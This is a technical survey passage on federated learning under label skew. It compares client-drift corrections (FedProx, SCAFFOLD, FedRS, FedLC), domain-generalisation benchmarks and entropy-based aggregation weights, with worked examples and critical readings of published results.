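Drift also affects a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% turn out as predicted. In *FedCal*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that calibration and accuracy both worsened as they increased the label skew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients. One client with skewed data had a severely underconfident model. They also proved a lower bound on the global model's calibration error that grows with the label differences between clients.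 But the bound shrinks with the square of the number of rounds, so it is weak evidence that long training runs must end up poorly calibrated. In their remedy, each client fits a small function that rescales the model's outputs, and the server averages these functions. This cut the calibration error on the pooled distribution by 48% on average compared with the best alternative.

### Keeping the clients close together: FedProx and SCAFFOLD

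Most of the well-known remedies for drift change the local training and leave the averaging alone. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, in which client i minimises its own loss F_i plus a penalty for leaving the global model θ:

F_i(θ_i) + (μ/2) ‖θ_i − θ‖².

The penalty adds μ(θ_i − θ) to the gradient, which pulls the local model toward the global model more strongly the further apart they are. When μ = 0 and all clients do the same amount of local work, FedProx is the same as FedAvg.

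In the one-parameter example, if both clients fully minimise their penalised loss, the global model settles at 0.50 with μ = 0, at 0.60 with μ = 1 and at 0.72 with μ = 10. Increasing μ shrinks the bias but never quite removes it. It also slows progress, as each round removes 62% of the remaining distance to the settling point at μ = 1 but only 16% at μ = 10.

The convergence guarantee of FedProx has a matching limitation. Li, Sahu and colleagues measure the disagreement between clients with

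B(θ) = √(average of ‖∇F_i(θ)‖² / ‖average of ∇F_i(θ)‖²),

which is 1 when all clients have the same gradient. Among other things, their guarantee needs B to be smaller than the square root of the number of clients in the round, or about 3.2 for the ten clients they used. In the one-parameter example, B is 1.4 at θ = 0, 2.2 at 0.5 and 8.1 at 0.7. Near the pooled optimum the clients' gradients cancel without being small, so B grows without limit there. The theorem therefore covers the approach to the optimum and leaves out a region around it. Li, Sahu and colleagues also say plainly that their theory does not show FedProx to be better than distributed training without local steps.

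*SCAFFOLD* (2019) proves that client drift makes FedAvg slow and unstable, and introduces stochastic controlled averaging, a method that aims to remove the bias in client updates. Each client stores a control variate c_i, an estimate of its own usual gradient, and the server stores their average c.

1. The server sends out θ and c.
2. Each client takes m local steps, θ_i ← θ_i − η(g_i(θ_i) − c_i + c). Subtracting c_i removes the pull that is peculiar to the client, and adding c puts the federation's average pull in its place.
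3. The client replaces c_i with c_i − c + (θ − θ_i)/(mη). With plain gradient steps, this equals the average gradient that the client met along its path.
4. The server averages the models and updates c from the changes in the control variates.

At θ = 0.75 in the example, the two clients' gradients are 0.75 and −0.75. Once the control variates have reached these values, their average, c, is 0 and the corrected step is zero for both clients, however many local steps they take. With ten local steps per round and control variates that start at zero, SCAFFOLD gets within 0.01 of the pooled optimum in five rounds, while one-step averaging takes 20.

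This correction requires each client to send a second vector as large as the model and to keep its estimate c_i between rounds. A phone that trains only once cannot use its c_i, and one that returns after a long absence corrects its steps with an outdated estimate.

### Correcting the label scores: FedRS and FedLC

FedProx and SCAFFOLD make no use of labels. Two other methods address the softmax scores directly. FedRS, which Xin-Chun Li and De-Chuan Zhan introduced in 2021, uses a restricted softmax during local training:

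p_c = exp(s_c z_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j z_j).

In FedRS, the factor s_c is 1 for labels that the client holds and a constant between 0 and 1 for absent labels. It also multiplies the gradient for an absent label's weights. If the constant is 0, those weights keep their values from the global model, and if it is 1, the loss is the ordinary one. FedRS does not help with rare labels, because it treats a label with one example the same as a label with a thousand.

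Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to rare labels with federated learning via logits calibration (FedLC). Their loss lowers every score by an amount that depends on n_c, the client's number of examples of label c:

−log [ exp(z_y − τ n_y^(−1/4)) / Σ_c exp(z_c − τ n_c^(−1/4)) ].

The published formula leaves the true label out of the sum. Including it makes the loss ordinary cross-entropy on shifted scores. The shift penalises rare labels during training, so the model has to give them higher scores to reach the same loss. The constant τ sets the size of the shift.

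Hospital A has 480 scans with label 1, 120 with label 2 and none with label 3. With τ = 1, the handicaps are 0.21 and 0.30 for the first two labels and infinite for the third. The infinite handicap removes label 3 from the sum, so local training no longer pushes its score down. The gap between labels 1 and 2 is only 0.09. Exactly compensating for their fourfold difference in frequency would require a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, which means a τ of about 16. At small values of τ, FedLC therefore mostly protects absent labels, much as FedRS does. The developers of fluke, a library of federated-learning algorithms, likewise describe the loss in its *FedRS* implementation as very similar to FedLC's.

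FedLC's derivation assumes that the inputs within each label look the same at every client. Zhang and colleagues instead define label skew as a setting where the probability of each label given the input is fixed, a condition the blurred scan above would violate. FedLC and FedCal both use the word "calibration" but have different aims. FedLC minimises the average error rate over labels, weighting every label equally, and does not try to match stated probabilities to observed frequencies.

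### How much the corrections gain

The image-classification comparisons below all use a pooled test set. They measure how much of the accuracy lost to drift each correction recovers, but do not test whether it helps on held-out domains or under a new label mix. The CIFAR-10 test set also has the same number of images for every label, as FedLC's loss assumes.

Li, Sahu and colleagues report that FedProx raised test accuracy by 22 points on average in highly heterogeneous settings. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of FedProx's penalty, because in the most heterogeneous settings 90% of the selected clients were too slow to finish their local epochs, and FedAvg discarded those clients' work while FedProx used it.

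Two later comparisons on CIFAR-10 included every client's updates in the global model. Zhang and colleagues used 20 clients and 400 rounds. *ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods, not including FedLC, over 100 rounds.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues, α = 0.05 | Zhang and colleagues, two labels per client | Ashraf and colleagues, α = 0.5 | Ashraf and colleagues, α = 0.1 |
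|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 37.6% | 52.2% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| FedProx | 39.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 61.0% |
| SCAFFOLD | 38.8% | 53.9% | 68.3% | 60.8% |
| FedRS | 44.4% | 55.9% | 66.0% | 59.5% |
| FedLC | 54.6% | 61.9% | | |

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, FedProx and SCAFFOLD always gain less than two points over FedAvg, while FedRS gains 4 to 7. In the benchmark by Ashraf and colleagues, FedRS trails FedAvg slightly, and SCAFFOLD's largest lead over FedAvg, 4.4 points at α = 0.3, vanishes at α = 0.1. Ashraf and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs, so small differences mean little. Their FedAvg scores on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, look like a misprint because they rise from 83.8% at α = 0.3 to 90.2% at the more skewed α = 0.1, while all nine other methods get worse.

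FedLC's 17-point lead at α = 0.05 is far larger than any other gain, but its advantage depends heavily on the amount of local training. At α = 0.5, Zhang and colleagues found 70.4% for FedLC and 54.3% for FedAvg with one local epoch per round, and 82.0% and 80.6% with 20 epochs. If the gain came mainly from preventing drift, it should grow with the number of local steps, because more steps cause more drift. Instead, FedAvg improved by 26 points and nearly caught up. Much of FedLC's advantage at one epoch therefore seems to be faster learning within a fixed number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues also note that the model is undertrained when clients do too little local training.

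*FedCC* (2026) adds a reason to doubt that FedLC's loss helps much when local training is long. With ten clients, 20 local epochs and α = 0.05, local models trained in the ordinary way scored 60.0% on their own clients' test data and 10.1% on the global test data. Those trained with FedLC's loss scored 60.5% and 11.0%. Zhang and colleagues had found that the loss clearly improved local models' average accuracy per label, but they measured it after a single epoch that started from a well-trained global model. Over 20 epochs, a local model may lose its ability to recognise labels its client lacks even when the loss no longer pushes their scores down, because the shared features keep changing.

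The older methods still serve as baselines in 2026, and SCAFFOLD's results vary the most. *FedReason* (2026) tests a server whose averaging rule is written by a language model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this method beat FedAvg by 0.4 to 2.3 points, but SCAFFOLD was the most accurate in every case.

*OmniMed-FL* (2026) reports the opposite on clinical data with five clients and α = 0.1. It measures macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every label equally. Clients that trained alone averaged 0.297, FedAvg reached 0.662 and FedProx 0.737, while a version of SCAFFOLD reached only 0.070. That version used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, and the paper attributes the low score to this adaptation. The explanation is plausible, since (θ − θ_i)/(mη) is an average gradient only if every step is the learning rate times a gradient. The gap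 between FedAvg and FedProx was no larger than the spread between the two runs of each method, so the experiment does not show which is better.

Some remedies leave the global model biased and correct its scores at each client. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) tests such a corrector on skin-lesion images. The largest client listed has 12,413 images, of which 34.0% belong to the most common class and 0.9% to the rarest. Each client learns one scaling factor and one shift per label, applies them to the scores and does not share them. A hospital that did not take part in training receives the global model without a corrector, and would need its own labelled images to fit one.

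## Label skew and accuracy on unseen clients and domains

The tests that compared FedAvg with FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedLC used pooled test sets. Measuring how label skew affects accuracy at a new hospital requires varying the skew among the training clients while keeping that hospital's data fixed. Several well-known experiments vary something other than the training clients' skew.

### New clients with a different label mix

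Achituve, Shamsian and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure accuracy on unseen clients in *Personalized Federated Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They divided CIFAR-10 into two parts and spread the first over 90 clients, with label mixes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution at α = 0.1. They trained a shared network on these clients and then froze it. They spread the second part over ten new clients, with α set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They plotted the generalisation gap, which is the difference in average accuracy between the ten new clients and the original 90. Their method, pFedGP, did best at every α, and they left several other methods off the plot because the gaps were too large.

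Under pFedGP every client, new or old, fits its own classifier on top of the shared features, so the experiment does not test a single global model. The classifier is a Gaussian process, which predicts an input's label from the labels of similar training inputs. Each client only has to tell apart the labels it holds. If α applies to each label separately, a new client holds about 2.3 effective labels at α = 0.1 and 6.9 at α = 1. Part of the difficulty at higher α is therefore that each client has more labels to separate, though Achituve and colleagues describe higher α as a larger distribution shift. The number of labels strongly affects accuracy on a client's own test data. In the paper's main comparison, with 50 clients and two CIFAR-10 labels each, clients that trained alone reached 86.2% on their own test data, while FedAvg's global model reached 56.4%.

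For a single global model, the α of the new clients has a simpler effect. Under label shift, its accuracy at a client is Σ q_k a_k, its accuracy a_k on each label weighted by the client's label shares q_k. Suppose the new clients' mixes come from a Dirichlet distribution with the same α for each of K labels. Averaged over many such clients, accuracy is the plain mean of the a_k, whatever α is. The standard deviation between clients is

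σ_a / √(Kα + 1),

where σ_a is the standard deviation of the a_k. With ten labels and σ_a = 15 points, clients' accuracies spread by 10.6 points at α = 0.1 and by 4.5 points at α = 1. So changing the α of the new clients changes how badly the unlucky ones do and leaves the mean alone. The α of the training clients is different, because it can lower the a_k themselves.

### Corrupted images

In *FOOGD*, Liao, Liu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among ten clients, varied the training α, and tested on clean images and on copies with changed brightness. All ten clients took part in every round, training for five local epochs each time.

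Their method, also called FOOGD, makes an altered copy of each training image with a Fourier transform and penalises any difference between the distributions of the originals' features and the copies' features. To measure that difference, the clients train a second, smaller network that estimates the direction in which features become more common. The server averages these smaller networks too, so each client compares its features with an estimate for the whole federation. (FOOGD also uses the smaller network to flag images that belong to no known label, which is a separate task.)

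| Dataset | Training α | FedAvg, clean | FedAvg, brightness | FOOGD, clean | FOOGD, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 86.5% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 83.7% | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 68.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 61.4% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 58.3% | 54.6% | 61.8% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 51.7% | 47.5% | 53.8% | 51.7% |

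The FedAvg columns show the effect of skew without the method. As α falls from 5 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, FedAvg loses 18.5 points on clean images and 19.6 on altered ones, with nearly all of the loss below α = 0.5. The brightness change lowers its accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 to 4.7 on CIFAR-100, with no trend in α on either dataset. The effects of skew and brightness are therefore roughly independent, and a model from skewed clients is worse on altered images mainly because it is worse on all images. Brightness is a mild change, though, since it leaves shapes and textures in place.

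Whether FOOGD protects against skew is less clear. On altered CIFAR-10 images, its lead over FedAvg grows from 3.2 points at α = 5 to 8.3 at α = 0.1, but on CIFAR-100 it shrinks from 7.5 to 4.2.

FedRoD, a baseline in the same paper, gives every client a personal classifier as well as the shared one. Its accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images rises as skew gets stronger, from 86.3% at α = 5 to 89.9% at α = 0.1. This is probably because classification is easier for a personalised model when its client holds few labels, which also complicates the Gaussian-process experiment.

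### Held-out domains with label skew inside each source

A change of domain is a harsher test than a change of brightness. The usual benchmark is PACS, which has photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A widely used design holds out one domain and gives each of the other three to its own client, with no added label skew. Liao and colleagues, *FedUDG*, and *Feature Diversification and Adaptation for Federated Domain Generalization* (Yang, Choi and colleagues, 2024) all ran FedAvg in this design.

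| Held-out PACS domain | FedAvg in Liao and colleagues | FedAvg in Yang and colleagues | FedAvg in *FedUDG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 91.0% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Art painting | 97.2% | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| Cartoon | 62.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| Sketch | 35.3% | 73.9% | 81.1% |
| Average | 71.5% | 77.4% | 82.2% |

The three papers test the same algorithm on the same four domains with a network of the same size (ResNet-18), but accuracy on sketches ranges from 35% to 81%. Liao and colleagues trained from scratch, while the other two started from a network pretrained on a large photo collection, and the remaining training settings also differ. This gap is larger than most effects of label skew, so a skewed-label result from one paper can't be compared with an even-label result from another.

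Yang and colleagues varied the skew within a single paper. They divided each of the three training domains among ten clients, so each of the 30 clients saw one style. Within each domain, they distributed the labels evenly, with α = 0.5, or with α = 0.1. Ten random clients trained in each of 120 rounds. They did not run FedAvg, but their baselines, FedProx and SiloBN, are fair stand-ins. SiloBN is close to FedAvg, except that each client keeps its own running means and variances in the batch-normalisation layers. FedProx came within 0.4 points of FedAvg when Yang and colleagues averaged over three datasets without label skew.

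The proposed method, FedFD-A, changes both training and use. During training, the client processes every image in two ways. One is the ordinary way. The other normalises the image's features with a random blend of the image's own statistics and the global model's,

μ = u μ_image + (1 − u) μ_global,

with a new u between 0 and 1 for each channel of features, and the same blend for the standard deviation. The loss penalises wrong labels on both versions and any distance between their features. When the finished model receives an image from a new domain, a small extra network sets how far to lean on that image's own statistics.

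| Held-out PACS domain | SiloBN, α = 0.5 | SiloBN, α = 0.1 | FedFD-A, α = 0.5 | FedFD-A, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 92.8% | 84.4% | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| Art painting | 74.8% | 61.6% | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| Cartoon | 75.5% | 69.1% | 82.0% | 73.2% |
| Sketch | 71.7% | 59.9% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| Average | 78.7% | 68.7% | 83.2% | 77.6% |

Going from moderate to severe label skew lowers SiloBN's accuracy by 10 points on average. FedProx reaches a similar accuracy, 67.0% at α = 0.1. The change of domain alone has an effect of the same order. In the three-client design, FedAvg scored 91.4% on new images from the training domains and 77.4% on the held-out domain, a drop of 14 points.

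FedFD-A loses 5.5 points of accuracy between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, about half of SiloBN's loss, although it was not built for label skew. It may lose less because a client's feature statistics depend on its labels as well as its style, so blending in the global statistics also exposes the client to the labels it lacks. Yang and colleagues call the decrease under label skew slight, which seems an understatement, since their method drops from 85.3% with even labels to 77.6% at α = 0.1.

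*FedUDG* uses a setting in which most clients have no labels. It trains a second set of label scores, called semantic anchors, on the labelled clients only. An image at an unlabelled client gets a provisional label only when the ordinary classifier and the anchors agree on it with high confidence. The server then limits the unlabelled clients' share of the average to one half.

One of its experiments varies label skew while keeping the domains and the number of clients fixed. Twelve labelled clients hold three PACS domains, and 24 unlabelled clients hold pictures of the same seven kinds of object from another collection, DomainNet. When the labels within each domain go from an even spread to α = 0.5, FedUDG's average accuracy on the held-out PACS domain falls by 1.3 points, from 85.6% to 84.3%. Four baselines designed for held-out domains lose 1.5 to 1.8 points, and four designed for unlabelled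 clients lose 2.8 to 5.2. At α = 0.5, then, label skew has only a small effect on the methods designed for new domains.

The paper's other experiments use lower values of α on miniDomainNet, a seven-label subset of DomainNet with six domains, and VLCS, which has four photo collections and five labels. A label-wise Dirichlet split divides each training domain among three clients, only one of which has labels. The experiments don't include a FedAvg run at each α. The nearest substitute is FedGA, which changes how the server weights the clients. FedIIR is the strongest baseline in most settings. FedGA and FedIIR both train only on the labelled clients.

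| Dataset | Method | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniDomainNet | FedGA | 76.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% |
| miniDomainNet | FedIIR | 78.8% | 77.6% | 68.4% |
| miniDomainNet | FedUDG | 79.1% | 77.9% | 71.0% |
| VLCS | FedGA | 72.4% | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| VLCS | FedIIR | 74.3% | 73.3% | 61.0% |
| VLCS | FedUDG | 74.4% | 73.1% | 62.9% |

No method in the table loses more than two points of accuracy when α falls from 10 to 1, but the methods lose 7 to 14 points when it falls from 1 to 0.1. FedUDG beats the best competitor by at most 1.5 points and trails it slightly on VLCS at α = 1, so the choice of method matters much less here than the skew does. FedUDG beats FedAvg by 4.4 points in the version of the PACS experiment with nine clients and even labels, but 3.4 of those points come from the unlabelled clients' images, which FedAvg could not use.

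### Splitting domains instead of labels

The benchmark by Bai and colleagues instead controls how the training domains are spread across clients and does not control the label distribution. The domain-mixing parameter λ sets the spread in two steps.

1. Assign domains to clients as separately as possible. If there are no more clients than domains, take the domains from largest to smallest and give each to the client with the fewest examples so far. If there are more clients than domains, start with one client per domain, then let each further client join the domain whose clients currently have the most examples each.
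2. Blend this assignment with an even one. If domain d has n_d examples, C is the number of clients and m_d is the number of clients assigned to d in step 1, then client c receives

n_{d,c} = λ n_d / C + (1 − λ) n_d / m_d

examples if step 1 gave it domain d, and only λ n_d / C otherwise.

Bai and colleagues illustrate step 1 with two clients and five domains of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 examples. At λ = 0, one client gets the four small domains and the other gets the large one, so each has 100 examples. At λ = 0.1, 5% of each domain moves to the other client, so the large domain splits 95 to 5. At λ = 1, each client gets half of each domain. Each example goes to exactly one client at every λ, so the pooled data do not change.

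One study compared 14 methods on seven datasets with 100 clients, using a separate held-out domain to choose each method's settings and stopping point. The baseline labelled FedAvg trains with Adam, a close relative of AdamW.

| Dataset | Test data | All data in one place | FedAvg, λ = 1 | FedAvg, λ = 0.1 | FedAvg, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, after training on cartoons and sketches | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
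| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FEMNIST | Characters by new writers | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Py150 | Code from new repositories | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photos from 48 new cameras | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | Faces, from groups present in training | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CivilComments | Online comments, from groups present in training | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

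The figures are accuracies, except for iWildCam, where they are macro-F1 scores. The paper lists "Painting" as the PACS test domain, but this is evidently a mistake for the photo domain, because the art paintings are used for validation.

The PACS score does not change even at λ = 0, where each client has only about 50 images, all cartoons or all sketches. This is weak reassurance, because the held-out domain, photos, is easy. The ratio of the score without any test-domain examples in training to the score with some is 0.96 for PACS and 0.45 for iWildCam, so training on photos adds little. FedAvg runs in the other papers also show that photos are an easy domain to hold out.

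On iWildCam the score falls by a third as λ goes from 1 to 0, but this drop cannot be attributed to domain skew alone because label skew rises too. λ controls which cameras each client holds and does not balance the species. At λ = 1 every client has the same mix of species, while at λ = 0 each has only the species that pass its own few cameras. The benchmark has no setting that changes one kind of skew without the other.

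The paper also divides FedAvg's score by the centralised score on fresh data from the training domains, which should indicate whether FedAvg failed to learn those domains. For iWildCam, the three ratios are 0.869, 0.714 and 0.571. These match the ratios from the scores on new cameras to three decimals, so they are probably the same measurement reported twice. The Py150 results are more informative. FedAvg keeps 99.8% of the centralised score on familiar repositories at λ = 0, while its score on new repositories drops from 0.68 to 0.64, so the small loss is on the new domains.

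Specialised methods mostly failed to improve on FedAvg when the test domain was new. The table shows selected results at λ = 0.1. DeepCoral and MMD make the features of different domains more alike. AFL trains for the worst-case mixture of domains. The last four methods in the table were designed for federated training with unseen test domains.

| Method | PACS | iWildCam | CelebA | CivilComments |
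|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| DeepCoral | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| MMD | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| FedProx | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| AFL | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| FedDG | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.53 | |
| FedADG | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.67 | |
| FedSR | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| FedGMA | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

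No method beats FedAvg on PACS, and on iWildCam only SCAFFOLD does, by 0.01. At λ = 0, FedAvg is the best on both. Several methods beat FedAvg by a wide margin on CelebA and CivilComments, because the test groups were already in the training data and only their proportions changed. Bai and colleagues write that only FedDG outperformed the baseline on CelebA, but their table lists AFL at 0.83 and FedDG at 0.53. DeepCoral and MMD compare domains within a client, so they reduce to the baseline when every client holds a single domain.

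In the same benchmark, Bai and colleagues raised the number of clients from 1 to 200 on PACS, with 50 rounds and one local epoch per round. They summarise the result as accuracy falling from 90% to as low as 10%, but their appendix shows that the fall depended on the method. Plain FedAvg and FedDG stayed roughly level, while the other methods degraded badly beyond ten clients, even at λ = 1, where all clients have the same mix of data. FedADG and FedSR failed beyond 20 clients.

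The total amount of data is fixed, so at 200 clients each one has about 25 images, which leaves little data for extra loss terms that compare images or domains. The collapse also depends on the training schedule, since FedADG reaches 0.94 with 100 clients in the main comparison. Many papers on unseen domains use three or four clients, and their results for the specialised methods may not carry over to larger federations.

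### When a label comes with a style

Client drift explains much of the harm from label skew on pooled test sets, but it explains failure on new domains poorly. Yang and colleagues cut local training tenfold and ran ten times as many rounds, which should reduce drift, but SiloBN's average accuracy on held-out PACS domains went from 80.8% to 79.7%. Bai and colleagues kept total computation fixed on PACS and found the best accuracy at only ten rounds, with longer local training in each.

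Another cause is present in the pooled data themselves. If label frequencies differ between domains, the style of an image is a clue to its label, and training will use it. The three hospitals make the mechanism concrete. Suppose that each has its own make of scanner, and that the features of every scan from hospital i contain a component s_i that the scanner leaves behind. Take the components to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another. A gradient step with η = 1 then changes the weights of label c along s_i, after the server's averaging, by

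w_i (q_ic − p̄_ic),

which is hospital i's change to the label's bias, multiplied by the hospital's aggregation weight.

When the model started from the pooled mix, label 1's bias rose by 0.30 at A and fell by 0.50 at B and 0.30 at C, but these changes cancelled in the server's average. The changes along the scanners' components were +0.18, −0.15 and −0.03, which couldn't cancel because they point in different directions. The model began to use A's scanner as evidence for diagnosis 1.

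This is correct for the federation's data. In the pooled data, knowing which scanner took a scan removes 46% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, so relying on the scanner raises accuracy on a pooled test set. But at a new hospital whose scanner resembles A's and which mostly sees diagnosis 3, the model will predict diagnosis 1 too often. FedProx and SCAFFOLD do not help, because the calculation describes a single local step, which is equivalent to centralised training on the pooled data.

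The worst case is a label that occurs in only one domain. Clients from other domains have no examples of it, so training raises the label's score for images in that one style and lowers it for images in every other style. If every horse in the training data is a sketch, the model may fail on a photo of a horse even though it recognises the shape. No client has a horse in another style that could correct the error, and reweighting the clients doesn't add one.

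Whether an experiment has this problem depends on how it splits the data. When Yang and colleagues divide each PACS domain among ten clients, a smaller α makes the clients' label distributions more uneven but doesn't change each domain's label totals. Changing λ doesn't change them either. In the pooled data, style therefore predicts the label no better at α = 0.1 than with even labels, so the ten points of accuracy that SiloBN loses must come mainly from what happens within and between clients during training.

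The split in *FedUDG* does alter them, because two of the three clients in each domain have no labels. If the split follows the usual label-wise recipe, a labelled client's share of a given label has a Beta(α, 2α) distribution. The chance that it gets less than 1% of that label's images in its domain is 2% at α = 1 and 43% at α = 0.1. VLCS has three training domains at a time, so at α = 0.1 a label has about a 32% chance of being nearly absent from the labelled data in all but one domain, and an 8% chance of being nearly absent from it in all three. With miniDomainNet's five training domains, the chances are about 10% for all but one domain and 1.5% for all five.

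That would fit both the larger losses on VLCS and their unevenness. At α = 0.1, all nine methods in the comparison score between 31% and 40% on the held-out VOC2007 collection. FedUDG falls from 67.9% at α = 1 to 39.9%, but its accuracy on the held-out Caltech101 collection stays at 95%. Since all nine methods do badly on VOC2007 and well on Caltech101, the data they share are a likelier cause than the algorithms. A label that is common in VOC2007 but scarce among the labelled clients would produce this pattern, though the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm it.

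Mixing domains within clients reduces the part of the problem that arises during local training. Yang and colleagues also tried three clients with two PACS domains each, so that every training domain appeared at two clients. SiloBN's average accuracy on the held-out domain rose from 80.8% to 82.1%. FedFD-A stayed at about 85.4%, presumably because its blended statistics already gave each client some exposure to the others' styles.

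## Aggregation weights when the target is unknown

Reweighting the clients changes which label mix the global model fits, but it cannot supply a horse in a style that no client holds. FedAvg weights hospitals A, B and C as if they were one dataset with the label mix (0.50, 0.27, 0.23). If a new hospital D will use the model and nobody knows its mix, the pooled mix is a rather arbitrary guess at D's. Hospital A gets 60% of the weight because it collected more scans, which tells us little about whether D will resemble A.

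### Weighting clients by the variety of their labels

Wu and colleagues guess that an unknown client has a spread-out mix of labels, and they give more weight to clients whose own labels are varied. Their argument starts from a modified measure of error. The self-information of an outcome z with probability P(z) is ln(1/P(z)), which is large when z is rare. The self-information weighted risk of a model h at client i multiplies each loss ℓ by this quantity:

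R_i(h) = Σ_z P_i(z) ℓ(h, z) ln(1/P_i(z)).

If we consider only labels, an error at hospital A has weight 0.22 on label 1 (probability 0.8) and 1.61 on label 2 (probability 0.2). Outcomes that are rare in training get more weight because they may be common at the target. But an outcome that never occurs at a client adds nothing to the sum, so hospital A's risk leaves out label 3, the label that its local training damages most.

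For M clients together, Wu and colleagues draw one example Z_i from each client and multiply the average loss Σ w_i ℓ(h, Z_i) by the self-information of the whole combination. Call the expected value R_joint(h), and let L(h) be the ordinary weighted training loss. Their Theorem 1 bounds the difference for the trained model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_joint(h) − L(h)| ≤ b H(Z_1, …, Z_M) − b Σ w_i H(Z_i) + E + c b √(V/n) + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

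Here b is the largest possible loss, H is entropy, n is the total number of examples, V (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the class of models is, and c is a constant. E accounts for the difference between the self-information weighted risk and the ordinary one. The weights visibly enter through the second term only, so the bound is lower when high-entropy clients have more weight. The resulting rule is

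w_i = exp(H_i) / Σ_j exp(H_j),

where H_i is the entropy of client i's label counts. Each client sends this one number to the server before training starts, and local training stays as it was. Since exp(H_i) is the effective number of labels, a client's weight is simply proportional to it. Hospitals A, B and C have 1.65, 2 and 1.65 effective labels, which gives weights of (0.311, 0.377, 0.311) and a label mix of (0.311, 0.251, 0.438).

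This mix is closer to uniform than FedAvg's, but most of the change comes from ignoring client size, since equal weights would give (0.333, 0.233, 0.433). Hospital C's 100 scans now count as much as A's 600, so each scan at C has six times the influence of one at A. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted scans that would give the same variance, falls from 1,000 to about 620.

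The theorem supports the rule only loosely. Maximising Σ w_i H_i exactly would put all the weight on hospital B, the client with the highest entropy. Hospital B has no scans of label 1, so the model would never learn the diagnosis that makes up half the pooled data. Wu and colleagues say they cannot do this because the true entropy of a data source is unknown, but their exponential rule also relies on estimated entropies, and the same estimates could be used to put all the weight on the client with the largest one. The exponential rule exactly maximises a different objective, Σ w_i H_i plus the entropy of the weights. The extra term spreads the weight across clients, but it does not come from Theorem 1.

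The bound is also very weak. No loss exceeds b, so R_joint is at most b H(Z_1, …, Z_M), which already bounds the gap whenever the joint entropy is at least 1. For 40 independent clients with similar entropies, the weighted term lowers this trivial bound by one fortieth. The remaining terms probably raise the total above the trivial bound, because E sums losses over every possible example. The gap is also a strange measure of generalisation, because it grows with the number of clients even for a model that has the same loss on every example at every client and so generalises perfectly. This happens because R_joint grows with the joint entropy and L does not.

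Finally, the proof assumes that the clients' data sources are independent, but Wu and colleagues motivate their work with the redundancy between sources. Their example is a fleet of drones that collect data over the same ground.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Wu and colleagues split each dataset among 100 clients, chose 40 at random to train, and left out the other 60. They split EMNIST-10, which contains handwritten characters in ten classes, with α = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 with α = 0.05. Each selected client made five passes over its data per round. The test set had the combined label mix of all 100 clients.

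| Weights | EMNIST-10, participating clients | EMNIST-10, mix of all 100 | CIFAR-10, participating clients | CIFAR-10, mix of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 96.7 ± 0.2% | 74.9 ± 10.5% | 56.5 ± 0.7% | 35.7 ± 1.0% |
| Client size | 94.7 ± 1.8% | 53.1 ± 12.1% | 53.3 ± 3.2% | 33.2 ± 0.3% |
| Equal | 96.2 ± 0.6% | 70.7 ± 13.2% | 60.8 ± 3.9% | 34.9 ± 0.9% |

On EMNIST-10, entropy weights score 21.8 points higher than size weights, and equal weights score 17.6 points higher. The 4.2-point difference between entropy and equal weights is well within the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, entropy weights score 0.8 points higher than equal weights on the test set but 4.3 points lower on the participating clients' own data.

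The test set that Wu and colleagues call out-of-distribution is best described as a target with a new label mix. With a label-wise Dirichlet split at α = 0.05, the 40 training clients would hold 40% of a label's images on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so their pooled mix would be quite uneven. The test mix is uniform on CIFAR-10, as the method assumes. The test set also includes the training clients' share of the data, and a single average over all 100 clients cannot show whether the model did badly on some of the 60 absent clients.

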